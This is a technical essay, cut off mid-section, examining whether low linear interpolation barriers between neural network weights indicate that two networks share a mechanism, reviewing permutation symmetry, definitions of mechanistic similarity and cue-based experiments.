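# Is a Low Interpolation Barrier Necessary or Sufficient for Two Neural Networks to Share a Mechanism?

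## The interpolation barrier and the two claims made about it

The interpolation barrier between two neural networks is the rise in error along the straight line between their weights. Researchers first measured it to learn how training works. Some now treat it as evidence about whether two networks solve a task in the same way, which is much harder to observe.

Two networks can have equal test scores without sharing a mechanism, which is the way a network gets from input to output. The term has several precise definitions. An image classifier may recognize an animal by its outline or by the grass behind it, and both methods work on photographs where the animal always stands on grass. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) starts from this contrast between shape and background and connects it to barriers. A barrier can be measured with only two sets of weights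 and some data, so measuring one would be an easy way to compare mechanisms if barriers revealed them.

### Measuring a barrier

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A network with n weights corresponds to a point in n-dimensional space (n is about 270,000 for ResNet-20, a small image classifier common in these experiments). The loss measures how badly the network does on a dataset, for instance as the average squared difference between its output and the right answer. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts at random weights, then repeatedly draws a small random batch of examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. A point where the loss ends up very low is called a minimizer. Training from a different random start, or with a different order of batches, normally leads to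 a different minimizer.

Now take two trained networks A and B with the same layers and layer sizes. For any number α between 0 and 1, multiply each weight of A by α and each weight of B by 1 − α, and add the results. That gives a third network, and as α runs from 0 to 1 these blends trace a straight line from B to A, with the two trained networks as its endpoints. Training never checked that the networks in between work. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, wrote the barrier as

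barrier(A, B) = sup over α of { L(αA + (1 − α)B) − [αL(A) + (1 − α)L(B)] }

where L is the loss and "sup" means the largest value anywhere on the line. The square bracket is the matching mix of the endpoint losses, which is what the loss would be if it changed evenly along the way. Suppose A has a loss of 0.10 and B a loss of 0.30, and the blends at α = 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 have losses of 0.40, 0.90 and 0.55. The matching mixes are 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25. The excesses are therefore 0.25, 0.70 and 0.30, and the barrier is 0.70 (strictly, at least 0.70, since three blends are not the whole line).

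An older definition, from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), subtracts the plain average of the endpoint losses at every α. The two definitions agree when the endpoints have equal loss. But if the loss rose evenly from 0.10 to 0.30, the older one would give a barrier of 0.10 even though the line has no hump, which is why Entezari and colleagues changed it. They also found that the barrier measured at the midpoint differed from the barrier over the whole line by less than 0.0001 in their experiments, and they reported barriers only at α = ½.

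Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is about zero (a "mode" is a minimizer). Networks that are all linearly connected to one another form a basin. Frankle and colleagues set the cut-off for "about zero" at a 2% rise in error. They copied a network, trained the two copies on different batch orders, and interpolated between the results. When they made the copies at the random start, the networks midway between the trained copies did no better than guessing, except for one small network trained on handwritten digits. When they copied ResNet-20 after 3% of its training on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the trained copies were linearly connected. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) name two settings in which straight low-loss paths commonly appear, which are shared early training and adjustment of the weights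 for symmetry. Curved low-loss paths are much easier to find, even between networks with no common history.

A barrier depends on the dataset and the measure used to compute it. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Frankle and colleagues found slightly higher barriers on the training images than on the test images. Copies of the classifier ResNet-50 became connected later in training when measured on the training images, and copies of another classifier, Inception-v3, never became connected on those images in the range the study examined. The choice between loss and accuracy can matter more. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged very wide networks and got blends that were about as accurate as the endpoints but had a clearly higher loss, because their confidence was badly scaled. Multiplying all the output scores by a single well-chosen number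 brought the loss barrier close to zero without changing any predicted label.

### Two units that change places

Some barriers have nothing to do with what the networks compute. The smallest example has one input and two hidden units, each of which applies relu, the function that leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero:

f(x) = v₁·relu(u₁x) + v₂·relu(u₂x)

With incoming weights u = (1, −1) and outgoing weights v = (1, −1), the network computes f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x) = x. For x = 3, the first unit contributes 3 and the second contributes 0. For x = −3, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes −3.

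Swapping the two units along with their weights makes both the incoming and outgoing weights (−1, 1). The output is still x, since only the order of the units has changed. But averaging the original and swapped weights gives all zeros, so the network at the midpoint outputs 0 for every input. If the task is to return x and the loss is squared error, both endpoints have a loss of 0 and the midpoint has a loss equal to the mean of x², which is the height of the barrier.

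At any α along the line, the blend's weights are 2α − 1 times those of the original network, and since two layers of weights multiply each other, its output is (2α − 1)²·x. At α = ¾ the output is x/4 and the loss is 9/16 of its peak, though a classifier that used only the sign of the output would still make no mistakes. The size of the barrier also depends on the data. With the same weights, it is ⅓ for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and about 33 for inputs spread evenly between −10 and 10.

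*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) defines a parameter symmetry as a change of weights that leaves the output the same on every input. One example is permutation symmetry, the reordering of hidden units, which exists in any ordinary layer. If W₁ holds the weights into the layer, W₂ the weights out of it, and P is a matrix that shuffles rows, then PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ compute the same function as W₁ and W₂, because P and Pᵀ cancel. There are other parameter symmetries, such as rescaling a unit's weights. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3498 reorderings for a three-layer network with 512 units per layer and 10^55109 for ResNet-50, compared with about 10^82 atoms in the observable universe. Training does not favor one order over another, so two independent runs will practically never put corresponding units in the same places.

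The remedy, called alignment, is to reorder B's units to match A's as closely as possible before interpolating. In the two-unit case, swapping the units back turns the copy into the original, and the barrier disappears. For real networks, Ainsworth and colleagues pair up units either by how similarly they respond to the same data or by how close their weights are. Finding the best pairing by weights is computationally hard once a network has more than two layers, so their algorithm looks for a good pairing instead, improving one layer at a time while holding the others fixed.

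### The conjecture of 2021

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most SGD solutions to a given task belong to a set of networks whose units can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. The formal statement applies only to networks above some unspecified width (the number of units per layer), a condition that people often omit.

The original evidence was indirect. The original paper proved a version of the claim for networks with one hidden layer at their random starting weights. The theorem bounds the gap between the blended network's output and the blend of the two networks' outputs, and the bound shrinks like h^(−1/(2d+4)), where h is the width and d the number of inputs. For images of 784 pixels the exponent is −1/1572, so (ignoring logarithmic factors) halving the bound means multiplying the width by 2^1572. The theorem is therefore only a proof of principle.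 For trained networks, the paper compared barriers between independent runs with barriers between one network and shuffled copies of itself, over more than 3,000 networks, and found the two very similar. This is what one would see if independent runs were shuffled copies, but similar barrier heights don't prove that they are. A direct search for good permutations worked on some shallow networks but failed on deep ones such as ResNet-18, where the barrier on CIFAR-10 was about 0.90, roughly the increase in error from perfect accuracy to random guessing among ten classes.

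Ainsworth and colleagues then gave direct evidence for the conjecture by finding the first zero-barrier line between independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. They also constructed solutions, which SGD would not find, that no permutation connects, so the conjecture can only be about the solutions training finds, not everything an architecture can represent. In the same year, *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reported a notable barrier between convolutional networks even after permutation.

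Whether permutation removes the barrier depends on the network's width. ResNet-20 needed about 32 times its usual number of units per layer before permutation removed the barrier. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) still finds large barriers after permutation at one and two times the usual width. It also traces how the result has been extended since 2022, first to networks with other kinds of normalization and then to transformers, which required a broader class of symmetries than permutations. For two-layer networks, *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* (Zhan, Li and Wu) derives a double-descent curve for the barrier that remains after permutation as width increases.

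Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, distinguish two versions of the conjecture that networks share "one basin up to permutation". In the weak version, every pair of networks has some permutation that connects it. In the strong version, each network gets one fixed permutation, after which all the networks connect to one another. Only the strong version would give a single basin. They found evidence only for the weak version, plus a hint that barriers among three networks fall as width grows.

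The conjecture is therefore fairly well supported for pairs of very wide image classifiers and unproven for networks of ordinary size. It is hard to refute for ordinary networks because a failed search does not show that no good permutation exists. Ito and colleagues found that their ResNet-20 pairs at 32 times the usual width had an average accuracy barrier of 2.7 percentage points with no permutation and 5.1 points with the permutation that weight matching found. The spreads overlap, but permutation can hardly be the whole reason wide networks have low barriers.

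### Necessary and sufficient

Two different claims link barriers to mechanisms, and each is the converse of the other.

The "necessary" claim is that a shared mechanism implies a low barrier. If it is true, a high barrier proves that two networks work differently. Lubana and colleagues argue for a version of this claim, that two models must rely on different mechanisms if they lack linear connectivity up to the symmetries of the architecture.

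The "sufficient" claim is that a low barrier implies a shared mechanism. Much of its appeal comes from *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, in which Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned many copies of one language model and found that the linearly connected clusters among them corresponded to different ways of handling unusual sentences. They grouped the models by the convexity gap, a stricter measure related to the barrier. A correspondence on three text tasks does not establish that a low barrier implies a shared mechanism in general.

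| | Low barrier | High barrier |
|---|---|---|
| **Same mechanism** | Fits both claims | Refutes "necessary" |
| **Different mechanism** | Refutes "sufficient" | Fits both claims |

The two-unit network and its swapped copy belong in the top right cell. They contain the same units doing the same work, so they share a mechanism on any sensible reading, yet the barrier between them is as high as it can be on this data. The "necessary" claim is therefore false unless it allows for symmetry. Lubana and colleagues' version does so by replacing the raw barrier with the lowest barrier obtainable when an architectural symmetry is applied to one of the networks.

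This repair makes the test less able to tell networks apart. Each symmetry added to the allowed list can lower that minimum but never raise it, so pairs can move only from the right column to the left. This makes counterexamples to the "necessary" claim less likely and counterexamples to the "sufficient" claim more likely. If the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues held for every pair of networks trained on a task, no barrier would remain after alignment. The "necessary" claim would then be true, but it could never be used to detect a difference in mechanism. The "sufficient" claim would imply that all those networks share one mechanism, including any that rely on the grass.

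Ito and colleagues' explanation of why their unpermuted averages work gives a reason to doubt that step. They find that in sufficiently wide networks, the blend's output scores are nearly proportional to the sum of the two endpoints' scores, so the blend acts like an ensemble of the two networks. An ensemble does well when its members' answers combine well on the data, even if the members reach those answers in different ways.

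## What it can mean for two networks to share a mechanism

Researchers use at least five definitions of a shared mechanism, and two networks can meet some but not others. Two networks may share a mechanism in the sense that they make the same predictions on the training distribution, compute the same function on every input, have the same invariances, follow the same internal steps, or have the same internal representations.

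In most of the examples below, a classifier must tell cows from camels. In every training photograph, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand.

### Same predictions and same function

Two networks have the same predictions when their outputs agree on inputs drawn from the training distribution. We can estimate this agreement on a test set without access to the weights. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys such measures under the name functional similarity. The condition is weak because any two classifiers that make no mistakes on these inputs satisfy it, even if one recognizes animals by their outline and the other by the ground they stand on.

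Two networks have the same function when their outputs agree on every possible input, including cows on beaches. Networks with the same function make the same predictions, but the two cow classifiers show that the reverse is not always true.

No sample of inputs can establish that two networks compute the same function, because they may differ on inputs outside the sample. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* with a backdoor, a hidden rule that only a special trigger activates. They trained a digit classifier on a dataset in which 10% of the images had a small black diamond and were labeled 9, whatever digit they showed. Comparing outputs on images without the diamond did not reveal the change.

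Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose an alternative that compares weights and needs no data. It treats two networks as equivalent if one's output is always the same positive multiple of the other's, and it works only for networks that multiply signals together instead of applying functions such as ReLU. The basic unit computes (l·x)(r·x), the product of two weighted sums of the input x. Swapping l and r changes the weights but not the product. Since the layer is a polynomial, two such layers compute the same function exactly when their coefficients match after merging terms like x₁x₂ and x₂x₁. The researchers think no tractable measure has these properties for ordinary networks.

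### Same invariances

Lubana and colleagues define a mechanism by the input attributes a network relies on. They build the definition in four steps.

1. Every image comes from a list of hidden attributes z = (z₁, …, z_m), such as the outline and the ground. The attributes vary independently, and each image corresponds to exactly one list.
2. A unit intervention sets one attribute zᵢ to a chosen value α. Applied to an image, it means recovering the list behind the image, changing that one entry, and generating the image again. The label stays as it was.
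3. A network is invariant to interventions on attribute i if its loss stays the same, on average over the values α:

   L(network on D) = average over α of L(network on D with zᵢ set to α)

4. Let I(θ) be the set of interventions to which the network with weights θ is invariant. Two networks are mechanistically similar when I(θ₁) = I(θ₂).

In the example, repainting the ground doesn't change the outline network's loss, and replacing the animal doesn't change the ground network's loss. The two networks have different sets of changes that leave their loss unchanged, so by this definition they have different mechanisms. Most people would want that conclusion, and we can apply the definition without looking inside the networks.

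This definition is also very coarse. With m attributes there are 2^m possible sets of invariances, so a study that varies only a cue and the rest of the picture can distinguish at most four mechanisms. A network that loses two points of accuracy when the cue changes and one that loses eighty both fail to be invariant to the cue, so they are in the same class unless the study sets a tolerance that separates them.

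Two networks can also have equal sets of invariances and still give opposite answers. For example, one network might add one point for a cow's outline and one point for grass, and answer "cow" only at two points. A second network might add the same points but answer "cow" at one point or more. Both classify every training photograph correctly. If the ground is then randomized, with cows and camels equally common and each kind of ground equally likely, the first network fails on cows on sand and the second fails on camels on grass, each a quarter of all photographs. Randomizing the outline instead also makes each network fail on a quarter. Neither network is invariant to either change, so both sets are empty and therefore equal, and both networks lose the same amount of accuracy. Yet they disagree about every photograph in which animal and ground conflict.

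Another problem arises when attributes duplicate one another. Lubana and colleagues prove that a network invariant to each of two unit interventions is also invariant to both at once, so testing attributes one by one would be enough. But their proof assumes that the output stays the same on every image, including images that an earlier intervention has already altered, while their definition of invariance requires only that the average loss on the dataset stays the same. Suppose six cues each reveal the label, and one network takes a majority vote over cues 1 to 3 while another votes over cues 4 to 6. Changing any single cue never changes either vote, so both networks are invariant to all six interventions and count as mechanistically similar, although they use no cue in common. Changing cues 1 and 2 together breaks the first network but not the second. The independence of the attributes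 in step 1 would rule this case out, but the cue datasets in the paper's own experiments deliberately tie a cue to the label.

Two networks that compute the same function always have the same invariances, whatever happens in their hidden layers, because the loss depends only on the outputs. Lubana and colleagues accept this consequence. Multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing another's by it leaves the predictions unchanged, and they call the resulting networks mechanistically similar. Despite its name, mechanistic similarity in their sense concerns behavior on altered inputs, so it can't distinguish two networks that compute the same function in different ways internally.

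### Same steps

Researchers compare routes by intervening inside the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduced one way to do this and illustrates it with the task of adding three numbers a, b and c. A person might add a and b first, then add c. Researchers take that algorithm as a hypothesis, pick out the hidden units that might hold a + b, and test the match with an interchange intervention. They run the network on a base input but replace some hidden values with those the network produces on another input, the donor.

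Two networks can compute the same function through different steps. For example, one network might have hidden values (a + b, c) and another (a, b + c), with both adding their two hidden values to get the output. The difference shows when the partial sum from a donor input replaces the one from a base input. With base (1, 2, 3) and donor (10, 20, 30), the partial sum in the first network becomes 30 and the output is 30 + 3 = 33. In the second network, the partial sum becomes 50 and the output is 1 + 50 = 51.

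The general definition uses a map τ from the states of the network to the states of an algorithm. In the compact form that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) takes from Beckers and Halpern, the algorithm abstracts the network if τ reaches every state of the algorithm and interventions on the algorithm have the same effect as the corresponding interventions on the network. Two networks share their steps when one algorithm abstracts both. An exhaustive check takes many runs even for a toy network. The handmade network in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) has 81 possible inputs, so there are 81² = 6,561 pairs of base and donor for swapping one intermediate variable, and 81³ = 531,441 combinations for swapping two variables from separate donors.

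If the algorithm specifies the full output for every input, two networks that implement it compute the same function, so they make the same predictions and have the same invariances. The algorithm must also have intermediate steps. One that only lists the right output for each input abstracts every network that computes the function, so sharing a mechanism would just mean computing the same function. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tie their notion of an interpretation to a chosen level of detail for a similar reason. They also cite earlier work by Méloux and colleagues showing that the relation between algorithms and network parts is many-to-many, so finding one algorithm that matches a network does not rule out others.

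Trained networks with equal accuracy can differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that track, with perfect accuracy, whether a string of bits has had an odd or even number of ones so far. For each network, they looked for the smallest group of hidden units for which replacing the units' values with a donor's made the output follow the donor more than 90% of the time. The group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. A different group size is only modest evidence of a different algorithm, since one network may spread across three units what another holds in two. The count also depends on the threshold. In one language model, with a threshold of 95%, the count went from two components to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy did not change.

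He and colleagues showed theoretically that networks can compute the same function through different steps. Every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin, one without loops, that behaves identically from input to output at any chosen delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay cannot tell the twins apart, however many are run. For one pair with four units, recording a single interior unit distinguished the twins with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

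### Same representations

The fifth definition compares the values in a hidden layer. Running N inputs through a network gives a table R of hidden values, with N rows and one column for each of the layer's D units. Two networks have the same representations up to a linear map if their tables satisfy R′ = RA for some invertible matrix A. (For layers of different widths, the natural version requires a linear map in each direction.) According to Klabunde and colleagues, the argument for ignoring such maps is that the next layer could undo A without changing the network's behavior. They also report the objection that any two tables of full rank pass this test when the layer has more units than there are test inputs. With 1,000 images and 1,024 units, for example, the comparison would be close to meaningless.

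Two networks can have the same representations at a hidden layer and still make different predictions, because their later layers can differ. For example, the layer may hold one value for the outline and one for the ground. If one network's output depends on the outline and the other's on the ground, the networks have different invariances. Matching representations at one layer can also result from different earlier steps. If both addition networks had a further layer holding the total, their representations would match there even though they add in different orders.

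The hidden values (a + b, c) and (a, b + c) are not linear maps of each other, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give identical values in the first network and different ones in the second. Hidden values can fail to be linear maps of each other even when two networks use the same steps. Suppose a copy of the first network has an extra unit that reads a and has an outgoing weight of zero. The copy uses the same steps, but no linear map can recover a from a + b and c.

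| Pair of networks | Same predictions | Same function | Same invariances | Same steps | Same representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared hidden layer; output reads the outline or the ground | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Strict and lenient point-counters | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both go by the animal's height, with cut-offs of 150 and 160 cm | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
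| (a + b) + c, with and without an idle unit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The height pair assumes that some training animals fall between the two cut-offs. Where the table has a "Yes" beside a "No", the sense marked "Yes" does not imply the one marked "No". The only implications that hold are that the same steps imply the same function, and that the same function implies the same predictions and the same invariances. Having the same representations neither implies nor follows from any of the others.

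In practice, comparing hidden values may still give a useful clue. Sun and Toneva hand-wrote six algorithms as transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 once. Four sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. For each network, they made 100 variants that kept its algorithm and were at least 96% accurate. They then scored how hard it was to tell two networks' families of variants apart by linear comparison of hidden values. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Comparing whole families helps because a quirk such as an idle unit varies within a family.

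Looser comparisons are more likely to suggest a shared mechanism where there is none. In model stitching, a researcher joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small connecting layer and checks whether the hybrid still does the task. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched together classifiers with very different biases, and even stitched clustered random noise into image classifiers. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* attributes such results to ordinary stitching's failure to account for the networks' invariances.

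### How far function and representation can come apart

The addition networks are handmade, so they don't show how common such cases are. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the whole range of possibilities for a network simple enough to solve exactly. It has two layers and no activation function such as ReLU, so its output for an input x is W₂W₁x, where W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it. The loss is the squared error.

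For any invertible matrix Q, the network with weights W₂Q⁻¹ and QW₁ has the same output because Q cancels in the product, but its hidden values are QW₁x instead of W₁x. Braun and colleagues write down every pair of weight matrices that reaches the lowest possible loss. They then compare hidden layers using the table of dot products between the hidden values of different inputs, a standard measure of which inputs a network represents similarly.

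Suppose the task is to return x₁ given two numbers, x₁ and x₂. One network has hidden values (x₁, 0) and another has (x₁, 5x₂). Both output the first hidden value, so they agree on every input. For the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), the first network's hidden vectors are identical, with a dot product of 1, while the second network's are (1, 5) and (1, −5), which point in nearly opposite directions and have a dot product of −24.

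The main result of Braun and colleagues is that two networks can compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with the same representation. Among all the optimal networks, and even among those whose overall map W₂W₁ is as small as possible, the hidden values can take almost any form. Braun and colleagues chose weights that arrange them in the shape of an elephant. But if one also minimizes either the size of all the weights or the size of the hidden values together with the outgoing weights, the hidden layer is fixed up to rotation and reflection, so the data alone determine the table of dot products.

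Some of this freedom is compatible with the linear-map reading. Replacing (x₁, 0) by (10x₁, 0) and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 multiplies every dot product by 100, yet a linear map still connects the two layers. The same holds for Q in general. Extra content such as 5x₂, which the task doesn't need and the output layer ignores, does break the linear-map reading. Consistent with this, Braun and colleagues' regressions found that hidden layers with extra content predicted the lean ones well, while the lean ones predicted them badly. The type of solution affected these predictions more than whether the two networks computed the same function.

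The result requires only that the hidden layer be at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output, and that the loss be convex and differentiable. Because it makes no assumptions about the data or the learning method, it supports a general claim about which networks can exist but is a limited guide to which ones training produces. SGD may rarely reach contrived solutions such as the elephant. Braun and colleagues show that random noise in the weights favors solutions with small hidden values and small outgoing weights, whereas noise in the inputs and the error on new data do not force the hidden layer into any particular form. They suggest that training methods that favor small weights may partly explain why separate networks end up with similar representations.

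The exact theory covers only linear networks. In a relu network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits, the hidden values of 1,024 images were rearranged into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set. Preserving the labels is a weaker condition than preserving the function, but changes that preserve the function exactly, such as adding idle units, also scrambled the table of dot products.

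### Which reading each claim needs

A stricter definition of a shared mechanism makes the "necessary" claim easier to satisfy, because fewer pairs of networks must have a low barrier, but it makes the "sufficient" claim harder to satisfy, because every pair with a low barrier must meet the stricter definition.

If sharing a mechanism means making the same predictions, then for accurate classifiers the claim that a low barrier is necessary amounts to the conjecture of Entezari and colleagues, and it no longer concerns mechanism. If sharing a mechanism means computing the same function, what the claim says depends on which symmetries we allow. If we allow every parameter symmetry, the claim is true by definition, because the change that turns one network into the other is itself a symmetry. If we allow a fixed list, such as permutations alone, a single pair of networks could refute it. The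 same two cases arise if sharing a mechanism means computing by the same steps.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that a low barrier is necessary for two networks to share a mechanism, where sharing a mechanism means having the same invariances. This is a bold claim because it requires a barrier-free line, up to symmetry, even between the strict and the lenient point-counters. If it is true, a barrier that remains after accounting for symmetry shows that two networks rely on different attributes of the input, which is what someone worried about the grass wants to know.

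If sharing a mechanism means making the same predictions, it is trivial to call a low barrier sufficient, because two error-free classifiers agree on the training distribution whatever the barrier between them. If it means computing the same function, a low barrier is not sufficient. Suppose two networks differ only in a weight attached to a pixel that is black in every training image. Every interpolation between them has the same training loss, so the barrier is zero, but the networks differ when the pixel is lit. The same example shows that a low barrier doesn't guarantee the same steps on every input, though it could still guarantee the same steps on the training inputs. A low barrier doesn't guarantee the same representations either, because changing the incoming weights of a hidden unit that has no effect on the output changes the hidden layer without creating a barrier.

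If sharing a mechanism means having the same invariances, the claim that a low barrier is sufficient could be true and would be useful. Someone could use photographs in which cows always stand on grass to infer that two networks with no barrier between them are sensitive to the same attributes. The networks could still give different answers for a cow on sand, just as the two point-counters give different answers.

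## The evidence that barriers go with different mechanisms

Most of the evidence that barriers accompany differences in mechanism comes from two studies. Lubana and colleagues added easy cues to images to control what their classifiers relied on. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned one language model many times with different random seeds and checked which pairs of the resulting models had barriers between them.

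### Conjecture 1

Lubana and colleagues state the "necessary" claim as their Conjecture 1. They conjecture that if two minimizers on the same dataset cannot be connected by a barrier-free straight line, up to architectural symmetries, then they must be mechanistically dissimilar. Here, that means the two networks have different invariances.

"Up to architectural symmetries" means that a barrier counts only if no symmetry removes it. In their experiments, Lubana's team tried only permutations, which they looked for with activation matching (pairing units by their responses to the same data). This search can miss a permutation that gives a lower barrier, so a barrier may remain after it even when some symmetry would remove it.

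The conjecture also covers only minimizers that SGD finds, a restriction that appears in the paper's setup rather than in the wording of the conjecture. This restriction is the reason for ignoring symmetries other than permutation. For example, SGD with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) tends to balance the sizes of the layers' weights, so training almost never ends at a copy with one layer scaled up and another scaled down, whereas it reaches permuted copies as easily as the original.

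To refute the conjecture, an experiment would have to find two networks that have the same invariances but are separated by a barrier that no symmetry removes. Most of the experiments could not have done this, because they compare networks that were built to have different invariances.

### Networks trained on a planted cue

Lubana and colleagues made three image datasets with cues that indicate the class. In the first, each CIFAR-10 image has a 3-by-3-pixel box whose position depends on the class. In the second, each image from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, has a box whose color gives the first digit of the class number and whose position gives the second. The third, Dominoes, attaches a picture of a garment to each CIFAR-10 image, with one type of garment per class. Networks tend to learn the simplest feature that predicts the label, so they learn the cue in preference to the original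 image. The researchers varied the share of training images that had a cue, and in some runs every image had one.

Four versions of the test set then show what a network relies on:

| Test set | What changes | Network that uses only the cue | Network that uses only the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| With cue | Nothing | Right | Right |
| Without cue | The cue disappears | About chance | Right |
| Randomized cue | The cue no longer matches the class | About chance | Right |
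| Randomized image | Another picture replaces the original, and the cue stays | Gives the class that the cue stands for | About chance |

The team trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13, two convolutional image classifiers, for 100 epochs (passes through the data), with some networks trained on images with cues and others on the original images. Randomizing the cue sharply reduced the accuracy of the cue networks but did not change that of the cue-free networks, so the two kinds had different invariances. The straight line between a cue network and a cue-free network had a barrier, and activation matching did not remove it.

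Curved paths were easy to find. A quadratic path between weights θ₁ and θ₂ has the form

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂

where t runs from 0 to 1 and θ₁₂ is a third set of weights that bends the path. To find θ₁₂, one samples points along the curve and trains it until their loss is low. This worked with images that had cues and with images that did not. But the path was good only on the kind of data used to find it, and accuracy on the altered test sets changed along the way.

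A curved path therefore can't distinguish mechanisms. The paper also gives a theoretical reason, building on work by Simsek and colleagues. If every layer has at least one more unit than the minimum needed for zero loss, and the activation function meets some technical conditions, a continuous path of zero loss connects any two zero-loss networks, even if they use different mechanisms. So only connectivity along a straight line could carry information about mechanism.

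The barrier between the cue and cue-free networks supports the "sufficient" claim, since a barrier-free line between them would have refuted it. It doesn't test Conjecture 1, which makes no prediction about networks with different invariances.

It is also unclear how much of this barrier comes from the cue. Entezari and colleagues found that ResNet-18 networks trained separately on identical data can have a large barrier between them, even after a search for permutations that would lower it. The natural control would be to measure the barrier between two cue-free networks trained from separate random starts, using the same matching method. The image experiments don't include this control, because they compare cue networks only with cue-free ones and with their own fine-tuned versions.

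### Fine-tuning at different speeds

In another experiment, Lubana and colleagues trained the cue networks for 100 more epochs on images without cues, using different initial learning rates. They then interpolated between each network's weights before and after this extra training.

- With a small or medium learning rate, there was no barrier on images with cues. The fine-tuned network also responded to the altered test sets much as the original did, so it still relied on the cue.
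- With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared, and the fine-tuned network ignored the cue.
- When every training image had carried the cue, a barrier appeared even with a small learning rate, and the mechanism changed as well.

They explain the last result by proposing that a network trained with a perfect cue ignores the picture entirely, so it has learned nothing useful for images without cues and its mechanism has to change.

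This is better evidence for Conjecture 1 than the comparison of cue and cue-free networks, because it includes pairs that behave similarly, and those pairs had no barrier. However, each of these pairs consists of a network and a slightly altered version of it. Yao and colleagues name shared training as one of the usual sources of linear connectivity, and a small learning rate keeps the network close to where it started, which would tend to preserve both its connection to the original and its reliance on the cue. The experiment doesn't show whether two networks that learned the same mechanism separately would also be connected.

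The evidence better supports the practical lesson that fine-tuning on clean data can leave a network relying on a cue, even when its accuracy on clean data is good.

### The proof for a small network

Lubana and colleagues also give a proof for a network with one hidden layer, whose output is the unweighted average of its ReLU units. They assume that both endpoints fit the training data exactly.

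Suppose that for some input, one unit's weighted sum is 2 in network A and −2 in network B. After relu, the values are 2 and 0, which average to 1. In the midpoint network the weighted sum is 0, so the unit outputs 0, which is 1 too low. A blended relu unit never outputs more than the average of the two endpoint units. Since all the units have the same positive outgoing weight, their shortfalls add up, so the midpoint's output is too low and its loss is above zero. For the line to have no barrier, each unit must therefore be on for the same training inputs in both networks, after reordering if necessary.

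The rest of the argument is that networks relying on attributes of different complexity can't have matching on-off patterns. Complexity, K, is the number of bends a network needs to read the label from the attribute. With K = 0, a single cut-off separates the classes. With K = 4, one class has values near −2, 0 and 2 (up to scale) and the other has values near −1 and 1. This part of the proof is less secure because it assumes that each unit is on with probability 1/(2K), which is undefined when K = 0, one of the two cases in the paper's own experiment.

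The theorem is also the converse of Conjecture 1, which is that a barrier implies different mechanisms. By the theorem, networks with different mechanisms of different complexity must have a barrier between them. A low barrier is therefore sufficient for a shared mechanism in this small model, except when attributes have equal complexity, which the authors consider possible in theory but unlikely in practice. The theorem would still hold if many pairs of networks had the same invariances and a barrier between them, contrary to the conjecture.

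In the accompanying experiment, two networks that relied on the K = 4 attribute, trained from different random starts, became linearly connected after permutation. Neither could be connected to a network that relied on the K = 0 attribute. The networks had 512 hidden units and learned from 50,000 inputs of 128 numbers each. This result directly supports the conjecture, since separately trained networks with the same mechanism could have had a barrier and did not. But the networks were shallow and the task was artificial, and a good permutation is much easier to find in a shallow network than in a deep one.

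### Creating a barrier on purpose

If a barrier indicates a change of mechanism, then forcing a network to the other side of one should change how it works. This is the idea behind connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), in which Lubana and colleagues start from a cue network with weights θ_C and train new weights θ to minimize the sum of three terms:

1. The classification loss is the ordinary loss on a small set of images without cues.
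2. The barrier loss is the average of |1 − L(blend)|, where the blend is a random point on the straight line between θ and θ_C and L is its loss on images with cues. Minimizing it pushes the loss along the line toward 1. For comparison, guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of ln 10, about 2.3.
3. The invariance loss compares the last hidden layer's average values for each class on images with cues and on images without. It is the squared distance between the two averages, averaged over the classes.

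Lubana and colleagues first trained the networks on 47,500 images, a chosen share of which had cues, and then fine-tuned them on 2,500 clean images. The table shows percent accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the training images had cues. The first three rows are averages over three seeds, and the last two come from an ablation that removed one term at a time.

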